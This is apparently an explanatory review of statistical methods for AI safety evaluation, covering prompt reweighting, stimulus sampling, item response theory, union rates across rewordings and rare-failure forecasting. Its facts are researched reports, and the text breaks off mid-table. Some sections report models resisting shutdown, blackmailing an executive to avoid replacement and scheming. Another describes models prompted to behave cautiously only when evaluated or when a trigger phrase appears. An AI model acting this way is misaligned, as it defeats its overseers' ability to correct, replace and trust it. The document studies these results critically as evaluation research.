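Suppose an automatic filter flags 10,000 out of a million conversations as possibly harmful. The evaluator replays 2,000 flagged conversations and 2,000 others, and finds 100 unsafe answers, all in the flagged group. The plain average of 2.5% would be far too high. Weighting each group by its share of all conversations gives 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0%, or 50 per 100,000. The flagged group contributes a standard error of about 5 per 100,000. A simple random sample of 4,000 would have had a standard error of about 35 per 100,000 and, on average,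 would have contained only two unsafe answers.

The gain depends on how few unsafe answers the filter misses. Each unflagged conversation in the sample stands for 495 others, so a single unsafe answer there would have doubled the estimate. The evaluator found none in 2,000 unflagged conversations, but the true rate among such conversations could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 150 per 100,000, three times the whole estimate. Ruling this out requires a much larger unflagged sample or separate evidence that the filter misses very little. For failures that occur once in ten million conversations, Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as future work, and they still want other tests aimed at rare dangers.

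Reweighting also works only if every relevant conversation had some chance of being selected. OpenAI's hard prompts don't meet this condition, because requests that the earlier models handled well were excluded. If a new model fails on one of those requests, reweighting the hard prompts won't reveal the failure.

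## The case for explaining differences between prompts

Reweighting, wider error bars and narrower claims are all ways to get a better average from a set of prompts, but some psychologists think the average is the wrong thing to refine. In the invented example of the bank email and the burglar story, model B was 10 points safer on average, but that figure didn't match the result on either prompt. Finding out why the two prompts gave opposite results would help an evaluator predict the result on a third more than the average would.

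### When one stimulus stands for a category

The usual complaint about testing a single stimulus is that the result may not generalize. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argued that the result may also have a different cause from the one the researcher names. In one of their examples, White witnesses to a staged robbery misidentify a Black actor more often than a White one, and the researcher concludes that White people have more trouble identifying Black people. But the two actors differ in many ways besides race, any of which could have made one of them harder to recognize. This is a failure of construct validity, meaning the test may not measure what the conclusion is about.

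Research on child witnesses went wrong in this way. Mock jurors watched a child or an adult give the same scripted testimony and rated how credible the witness was. Some studies found children less credible than adults, some found them more credible, and some found no difference. In 1989 Wells and two colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. Most of the earlier studies had used one child and one adult, so they had only shown which of the two was more convincing.

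Such a study can even find a significant effect in the wrong direction, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. Suppose adults are more credible on average, but half of each group falls in the range where the groups overlap. A researcher who picks one child and one adult at random then has a 10.7% chance of picking a child who is more credible than the adult.

Experts easily overlook this problem. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of a fictional study in which strangers gave directions to a man 88% of the time and to a woman 57% of the time. Of the faculty members who replied, fewer than 15% objected that only one man and one woman had asked for directions. When the description gave the pair's names, Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% objected.

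The same rewriting helps with AI results. "The model resists shutdown" sounds like a general trait. Changing it to "The model kept solving math problems after a notice that it was about to be switched off" shows readers that the result comes from one scenario and lets them think of other reasons for the behavior.

Wells and Windschitl make an exception for experiments that use the same stimulus in every condition. When two models are given the same scenario, differences between scenarios can't explain why one model behaves worse. But the evaluator may still be wrong about what the scenario measures. For example, a model that looks more attached to its own survival may just be worse at resolving conflicting instructions.

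### Plotting the effect of each stimulus

In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025) propose changing how psychologists choose stimuli and how they report the results. Their selection procedure, Mix-and-Match, is a reproducible way to apply stratified sampling to stimuli. Researchers then document their choices on a disclosure form. For a safety test, the strata might be combinations of topic and framing, such as direct requests about fraud and fictional ones about weapons.

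In the blog post *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) explains that the aim is to make sure the stimuli have an effect for the hypothesized reason. He says five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough for this, whereas methodologists such as Judd, Westfall and Kenny had called for dozens or more. But a small set limits what an evaluator can claim about prompts in general. Even if ten randomly drawn prompts all showed an effect, up to about a quarter of the prompt population might not show it (at 95% confidence).

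A stimulus plot shows the effect for each stimulus, sorted from smallest to largest. It also shows how much the effects would vary by chance if the true effect were the same for every stimulus. Simonsohn applies it to a study of when people think it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret. Participants judged 20 pairs of stories, in which a person did something either intentionally or unintentionally. On average, they found it more acceptable to reveal intentional acts (the average ratings were 2.55 and 3.20), but the difference was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 pairs.

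The largest effect came from a story about John, who cut himself either deliberately, to deal with emotional pain, or accidentally, while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting to get him help rather than to punish a transgression. The smallest effect, which went in the opposite direction, involved a woman who surprised her husband with opera tickets. Keeping that secret was hardly immoral. Simonsohn calls these explanations speculation, but a researcher could test either in a new study.

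Finding 11 significant results doesn't prove that the true effects differ between pairs. If the effect were the same in every pair, and each test had a 55% chance of detecting it, 11 significant results would be typical. To show real differences, the results must vary more than they would by chance, so the plot includes the expected range.

Simonsohn's second example shows that an average effect near zero can hide large individual effects. In the study, 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs of Black and White people in either an expansive "power pose" or a constricted one. Students chose Black partners about equally often in the two poses (22% and 23% of the time), so the original researchers concluded that pose made no difference for Black partners. But students chose one Black partner 47% of the time in the constricted pose and 13% in the expansive one, and pose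 had a significant effect, in one direction or the other, for about half of the Black partners. If pose made no difference for any of them, only about 5% should have shown a significant effect.

Ignoring direction, the pose changed the rate by an average of 12.7 points for the Black partners and 11.0 points for the White partners. Some of this is noise. Simonsohn couldn't look for an explanation because the original researchers didn't share the photographs.

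An evaluator could draw the same plot for two language models. In the worked example with 50 prompts and 20 repeats, B was safer than A by 3 points on average. Repeat noise alone gives each per-prompt difference a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the true gap were 3 points on every prompt, the sorted differences would run from about −13 to 19 points. The differences in the example have a standard deviation of 18 points, so they would run from about −37 to 43. The evaluator could then read the prompts at both ends and look for what sets them apart.

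### Misalignment tests built on one scenario

Many tests of whether models pursue goals of their own rely on a single scenario. In 2025, for example, Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still went on to further problems.

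*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes tests of 13 models, three of which (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. The three models had resisted at similar rates before this instruction, but afterward Grok 4's rate was at least 70 points higher than the other two. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told the models that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

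In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of the Google DeepMind interpretability team investigated why the models resisted. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. They compare this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. When they made clear in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The models also complied when the researchers removed the conflict by asking them to shut down after finishing the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the scenario has "too many confounders" to provide compelling evidence of a survival drive.

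Commenters on their post disagreed about what this means. One argued that a model might still have recognized that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, clarifying the instructions suppresses the behavior without showing that the worrying reasoning is absent. The researchers accept that their fix may not generalize and that some preference for survival may exist. Their narrower claim is that this scenario can't distinguish such a preference from an attempt to complete the assigned task. Their results support that claim well for the three models they tested, but they didn't test Grok 4, which had resisted shutdown the most.

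In another scenario, from Anthropic, a model reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Models often blackmailed the executive. A conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans might have explained this, so the researchers tried a version with no assigned goal, in which the replacement had the same priorities as the original model. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Removing the goal conflict ruled out one explanation, but the researchers could not tell whether the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

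In the UK AI Security Institute's *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize this kind of research and compare it with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted a chimpanzee called Nim to make the expected signs. They point out that the blackmail scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as the scenario's creators acknowledged. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

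Summerfield and colleagues also think the cover story often makes an ordinary result look alarming. A model that receives conflicting instructions about shutdown may follow either one. They suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless setting, for example by telling the model to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If it wavered just as often, the shutdown result would be weak evidence of a survival drive. If it wavered much more often over its own shutdown, conflicting instructions alone would not explain the difference.

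The insider-trading paper claims only to show that the behavior can occur in a single scenario, and it does not estimate how likely the behavior is in practice. Finding the cause requires more scenarios or controlled changes to one scenario.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the possible causes on a larger scale. They argue that earlier tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its users don't want, bundled several causes into each of a few scenarios. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios. In each, they can separately change whether the model has a long-term goal, whether it is under pressure to pursue that goal, how specific its hints are, and what is monitored (nothing, its actions, or its actions and reasoning).

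Ruan and colleagues' selection procedure may exaggerate the effect of the long-term goal. They first ran the scenarios with a goal and a light hint, and kept only those in which at least one model schemed. Some scenarios probably passed by luck, and those would produce less scheming in a second run even if nothing changed. A version without the goal could therefore look safer partly because the researchers didn't use its results to select scenarios.

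### Difficulty and discrimination

Educational testers face a similar problem, because exam questions differ in how hard they are and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates these properties together with each student's ability. Applied to safety, the students are language models and the questions are prompts. In a common version, the probability of a safe answer is

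1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's position on some trait, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as θ increases. These invented prompts show the effect for a cautious model (θ = 1) and a lax one (θ = −1):

| Prompt | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Cautious model safe | Lax model safe |
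|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −3 | 2 | Almost 100% | 98% |
| Sharp | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Blunt | 0 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

The very easy prompt provides almost no information about which model is more cautious. For a model with θ = 0, one sharp prompt provides as much information as 16 blunt ones, because information is proportional to a²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a safe answer.

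With a single trait and positive discrimination, the model with the higher θ is more likely to answer safely on every prompt, though the size of the gap can vary. If model A is reliably safer on the bank email and model B is reliably safer on the burglar story, one trait cannot explain the results.

### How many traits safety benchmarks measure

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two independent researchers fitted this formula to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts, using one answer per prompt from each of up to 192 models. They estimated each model's θ separately on each benchmark, then looked for broader factors that could explain why models did well on some benchmarks and badly on others.

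For the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also refused more on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89), but they tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. When these benchmarks are averaged, a model's higher scores on some partly cancel its lower scores on others, and whatever several similar benchmarks measure gets extra weight.

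The evidence against a single trait is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some of the statistical criteria favored two, and the researchers say they could not clearly decide between two and three. The contextual harm factor rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks scored by matching strings of text. This shared scoring method might account for part of their similarity.

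*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed results for 81 models on 398 prompts from a single benchmark, HarmBench. The prompts are direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Separate traits for the three types predicted held-out answers better than one shared trait. The copyright prompts differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorized it as well as on willingness to refuse. Even without the copyright prompts, two traits predicted slightly better than one.

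Stewart and colleagues then compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar estimated levels of overall refusal, and found 13 prompts on which the two groups differed. When they instead matched models on estimated refusal for each type of prompt, only one difference remained. The type of request therefore appears to explain most of the disagreement, which would support this view. But the groups had only 21 and 11 models, and the type-specific estimates came from the same answers they were meant to explain, so matching on them could have hidden real differences between the developers.

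### Short tests and suspicious patterns

Item response theory can also reduce the number of prompts a test needs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three tests of 25 prompts each, one per factor, and checked them on models they had not used to choose the prompts. The short tests ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full tests for refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.94), and a little less closely for truthfulness (0.83) and contextual harm (0.89). The correlations for random sets of 25 prompts were 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87.

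An adaptive test chooses each prompt based on the model's previous answers. With about ten prompts, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random prompts did. But with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also found adaptive testing effective on safety benchmarks, even though their prompts varied widely in discrimination.

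These results generalize from some models to others on the same prompts. They don't show that the full benchmark predicts behavior on new prompts. A short test that reproduces the full benchmark's score also reproduces the biases in that score.

Estimates for individual prompts can also reveal suspicious behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, but only on their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. These models then passed hard prompts while failing easier ones. A statistical check for such patterns caught 90% of the weakest-category runs and 97% of the trigger-phrase runs, with a 10% false alarm rate. It caught only 35% of runs in which models were more cautious on every prompt, because those models looked like ordinary models with a higher θ.

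### Patterns that need fresh prompts

Researchers who use mixed-effects models can reply that their method doesn't ignore individual prompts. A regression with a random slope also estimates a difference for each prompt, although papers seldom report these estimates. Simonsohn concedes this in a footnote, but argues that accounting for variation is different from exploring it.

The regression's estimates improve on the raw differences in a plot because partial pooling moves extreme results toward the average. In the worked example, an observed difference of 43 points on one prompt would become an estimate of about 37. With a single repeat, each observed difference could only be −100, 0 or 100 points, and a difference of 100 would become an estimate of 24. An evaluator who read the prompts with the most extreme differences after one repeat would be trying to explain results that were mostly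 noise.

An evaluator who tries too many explanations can mistake chance for a real effect, even if she moves the estimates toward the average. Suppose she checks 20 features, such as topic, length and fictional framing, and none of them matters. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one feature will look significant.

Picking the most discriminating prompts for a short test can greatly overstate how discriminating they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used one half to pick the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that ruled out implausibly extreme values raised this to 68%.

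A pattern found in one set of prompts needs to be confirmed on new ones. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that psychologists repeating a study use a new but comparable set of stimuli, in case the original result depended on quirks of the first set. If a stimulus plot suggests that fiction explains the gap between A and B, the evaluator could write 25 new fictional prompts and 25 new direct ones. With the same spread as before, the difference between the gap on fictional prompts and the gap on direct prompts would have a standard error of about 5 points. She would therefore have a good chance of detecting the effect only if fiction changed the gap by at least about 14 points.

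## The case for reporting the worst case

An evaluator who finds out why fictional requests widen the gap between two models has still learned only about typical fictional requests. For some harms, the model's typical behavior hardly matters. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one usable answer, however many times the model refuses first.

Rare failures also add up when a model receives many requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and so gives one harmful answer a day on average. People who take this view want evaluators to look for failures and report how many requests have one, instead of reporting only an average that can hide them.

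### The union rate

The union rate is the share of requests that draw an unsafe response under at least one tested wording. In this invented test, two models each answer ten requests in three wordings:

| Request | Model A unsafe under | Model B unsafe under |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three wordings | Wording 1 |
| 2 | None | Wording 2 |
| 3 | None | Wording 3 |
| 4 to 10 | None | None |
| **Average unsafe rate** | 10% | 10% |
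| **Union rate** | 10% | 30% |

An evaluator who used only wording 1 would get identical results for the two models, including which request failed. But B's developer has to fix failures on three requests, while A's has to fix failures on one.

The union rate is at least the unsafe rate for the worst single wording and at most the sum of the rates for all the wordings. It is close to the lower limit if the same requests fail under every wording, as with A, and close to the upper limit if different requests fail under each one.

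### Five wordings of 370 requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured union rates for five models from 2024 and 2025. They put each of 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks into five wordings: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Every model received the same text at a temperature of zero.

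One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled all 9,250 answers. It comes from a different developer than the five tested models. A person labeled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed well (κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Rewording hardly changed the average unsafe rate across the five models, which was between 8% and 13% for every wording. The researchers compared each rewording with the original for each model, and six of the 20 comparisons were significant after correction. The rewording made the model safer in five of those six, but in the other, GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate rose by 5.9 points in Chinese. These tests could easily have missed moderate effects, because few requests switched between safe and unsafe responses.

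The union rates were well above the rate for any single wording:

| Model | Original wording | Average of five wordings | Worst single wording | Union | Union minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 5.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 12.9 points |
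| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 5.1 points |

The two Gemini models resemble the invented pair. They score almost the same on the original wording. Pro is 3.7 points safer on average, but its union rate is 7.3 points higher because its failures are spread over more requests.

Zhou and colleagues report that the confidence interval for the gap in the last column excludes zero for every model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the union includes every failure under the worst wording, so the gap can't be negative. The size of the gap and a check on whether chance could explain it are more informative.

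The researchers also sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, because five answers give a model more chances to fail than one. No request went from safe to unsafe on a repeat, although almost all of DeepSeek's answers differed in their text. Rewording exposed new failures on 9.2% of requests for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek. The check didn't cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap. Repeats would probably expose some failures too at the higher temperatures that many users get.

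Judging errors could also inflate a union rate, because a single false alarm across the wordings is enough to count as a failure. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model would have a union rate of almost 5% over five wordings. Repeating one wording can't rule out judging errors that depend on the wording.

Rewording may also have changed what the request was asking for. The judge found that only 82% of the indirect questions kept the original intent. However, excluding rewordings that had lost the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

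The same kinds of rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure with 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting excessive refusals. Depending on the model, 6 to 18% of these prompts were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. Among the harmful requests, 5 to 13% went from safe responses to unsafe ones. The two sets cover different topics, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but rewording seems to change borderline decisions in both directions. A developer could lower the union rate by making a model refuse more, so it makes sense to also report the union rate for wrongly refused harmless requests.

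### Requests that could be innocent

Many requests could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. They tested 20 models on these prompts and on paraphrases of the ambiguous ones, so that each ambiguous request had five wordings. On average, 53% of the ambiguous requests drew safe answers under all five wordings, 21% drew unsafe answers under all five, and 25% drew a mix. The union rate, which is the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer under at least one wording, was therefore about 47%, more than twice the share that failed every time.

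Some of the flips may be due to chance, because many of the models ran at their default temperature and the study reports no repeats of the same wording for comparison. The rates are also uncertain because the judge model may have passed some answers that people would call unsafe. In a check against human ratings, it scored answers to ambiguous prompts about 0.7 points less harmful than people did, on a scale from 0 to 3.

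Uppaal and colleagues apply the same idea across intentions, counting a task as safe only if the model answers its benign, ambiguous and malicious versions safely. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 answered all three versions safely for more tasks.

### What a clean test shows

A test that finds no failures still leaves room for some. If a share p of all prompts in a population would draw an unsafe answer, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is

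(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model's unsafe rate is 1%, the chance that it produces no unsafe responses to 300 prompts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A model with a higher unsafe rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. The 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate after 300 clean prompts is therefore about 1%. After n clean prompts, the limit is about 3/n.

The calculation requires independent draws. Sixty requests in five wordings each also make 300 prompts, but if the wordings of a request always succeed or fail together, there are only 60 independent draws, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%. An evaluator who tests 300 separate requests in five wordings each and finds no failures can put a 1% limit on the union rate (the share of requests that fail in at least one wording), but only for those five ways of wording a request.

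The limit also applies only to the population the prompts came from, such as last month's conversations. If the evaluator wrote the prompts herself, it isn't clear what that population is.

Even a valid 1% limit allows up to 10,000 unsafe answers per million requests. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million test prompts with no unsafe answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too small to measure by sampling answers and counting failures.

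### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers with access to these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular unsafe answer without seeing the model give it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such chances from a small test to predict how likely the riskiest request in a much larger deployment is to get an unsafe answer.

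The researchers convert each request's chance p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit this line and extend it to the size of the deployment.

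Suppose a test has 1,000 requests and the model refuses them all. The tenth-highest chance of an unsafe answer is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁶. Going from the top 1 in 100 requests to the top 1 in 1,000 has reduced the exponent from 8 to 6, or to three-quarters of its size. A straight line means that every further tenfold step reduces it by the same factor:

| Riskiest request out of | Chance of an unsafe answer | Source |
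|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared each forecast with the true value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten.

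Most of these forecasts were about one fixed harmful sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers and counted those that contained a key term. 75% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest chance of such an answer would exceed one half. None of their tests extended beyond three orders of magnitude, and the small and large sets always came from the same source.

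Later tests gave mixed results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic messages from WildChat to forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest chance was typically 5 to 246 times the predicted one. The test was severe because the forecasts used only 44 prompts and these factors come from each model's worst deployment size. In a separate analysis with 5,000 prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five measures, including reply length and a similar offensive-word score for one small model.

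Their explanation for low forecasts also applies to larger tests. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to an unusual kind that makes a model likely to comply. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts predict its scores on this kind poorly, no way of fitting the forecast line will help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast, though they warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of safety.

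Angell and colleagues report a more favorable result. They had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated the chance that each rewording would get a harmful answer. Rewording a request could change this chance by several orders of magnitude, yet estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This was easier than forecasting a deployment, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and the random split put versions of the same requests in both groups.

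### Equal effort and hand-picked wordings

The union rate, the share of requests that fail under at least one wording, can only rise or stay the same as the evaluator adds wordings. In the study of 370 requests, testing one wording caught on average 53% of the requests that failed under any of the five, and testing three caught 85%. A team that tested a model with ten wordings would probably report a higher rate than a team that tested the same model with five.

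Repeating a prompt has the same effect when a model's answers vary. If each answer has an independent chance p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1%, this reaches 98% after 392 tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found published comparisons between a rate for one try and a rate for hundreds. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They also ran a model under many settings. The rate for single answers stayed near 20% under most of them, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries varied widely.

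The number of answers sampled can also change which of two models looks safer. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6%, with a single most-likely answer, to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama had the lower share at first but the higher share after 1,000 answers per request. However, very rare judging errors matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

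Zhou and colleagues put equal effort into testing each model, using the same five wordings and the same number of repeats. But they chose the wordings by hand, and three of the four rewordings relied on the same translation software. They acknowledge that the five don't represent a defined population. Their figure of 85% for three wordings therefore can't be used to estimate how many failures a sixth would add.

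None of this matters if the aim is only to prove that a failure exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt that use of adversarial testing from their criticism. Apart from judging errors, a union rate is also a lower limit on the share of tested requests that can be made to fail. If 28% failed under at least one of five wordings, at least 28% would fail under a larger set that includes those five. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have missed wordings that cause failures.

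Trying every possible wording wouldn't show which of two models is safer. If almost every request has some wording that succeeds, both would fail on nearly 100% of requests. The comparison is useful only for a stated amount of effort, such as five attempts by someone without special knowledge, and the evaluator has to decide whose effort to represent.

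## Whether changing the prompts changes which model looks safer

A buyer choosing between two models mainly needs to know which one is safer. She could rely on almost any test set if every reasonable set of prompts put the models in the same order, but if new prompts often reversed the order, she could learn little from a fixed set about which model would be safer on her own users' requests. The five views differ partly because they rest on different expectations about how often the order would change.

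### How often a close ranking reverses

In the worked example with 50 prompts, model B was 3 points safer than model A, with a standard error of 2.55 points. Suppose the evaluator draws 50 new prompts from the same source. If the true gap were exactly 3 points, A would look safer 12% of the time. But the first result may itself be off by 2.55 points or so, and the second will have an error of the same size. If the evaluator knows nothing else about the models, the two errors combine to

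√(2.55² + 2.55²) = 3.61 points.

A normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.61 falls below zero 20% of the time. A fresh set of prompts would therefore reverse the order about one time in five. With the same standard error, other gaps give these results:

| Gap on the first set | Gap in standard errors | Chance that a second set reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.4 | 39% |
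| 3 points | 1.2 | 20% |
| 5 points | 2.0 | 8% |
| 10 points | 3.9 | 0.3% |
| 20 points | 7.8 | Practically zero |

Even a gap that just reaches significance has an 8% chance of reversing.

Evaluators usually also know something about how much comparable models differ. If the true gaps between such models typically have a standard deviation of 2 points around zero, a measured gap of 3 points is probably partly luck, and the chance of a reversal rises to 35%. The calculation also assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the first set. Prompts from a different team of writers could shift the gap by an amount nobody can estimate from the first set.

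### Six models on four benchmarks

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University examined much larger changes to the test. The paper's October 2026 version covers six models from six developers. He used 2,617 test items from four benchmarks. The benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

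Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. One scaffold lets the model reason in stages with simple tools, and another has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has separate calls to the model answer each part, and combines the answers. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

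Consistent differences between models explained 1.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the model-by-benchmark interaction explained 1.9%. The models' relative safety therefore varied between benchmarks at least as much as their overall safety varied between models. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation and the choice of scaffold 0.5%, but these figures don't measure how often the ranking changes. A benchmark that is hard for every model lowers all the scores and can leave their order unchanged.

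This can make the overall scores misleading. Without a scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 89.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second, at 85.2%. But Gringras had to discard Gemini's results on sycophancy, by far the hardest benchmark, because a different Gemini model had produced them. Excluding sycophancy for Opus too raises its score to about 94%, 4 points above Gemini's.

Scaffolds changed the order too. These are the shares of sycophancy items on which each model resisted the user's opinion:

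| Model | Direct | Reasoning and tools | Second copy as critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Averaged over the five models, map-reduce changed the score by only 0.4 points, but on the same items Opus fell by 16.8 points and Llama rose by 18.8. Opus went from first place to third, and its lead over Llama shrank from 38 points to 2.4. With about 500 items per model, a gap between two models has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so chance can't explain these changes. The order of the last four models under map-reduce is much less certain, because less than 4 points separate them.

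Gringras looked for a cause in the partial questions the models wrote for themselves. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus's partial questions mentioned them about twice as often as Llama's. This may explain why the two models moved in opposite directions, but doesn't prove it, because the items on which a model repeats the user's opinions may also differ in other ways.

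### The same questions with and without answer options

In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two formats, once with answer options to choose from and once without. Removing the options raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. On a general knowledge test, which he included for comparison, it lowered the score by 9.2 points. The effect on sycophancy differed greatly between models:

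| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change |
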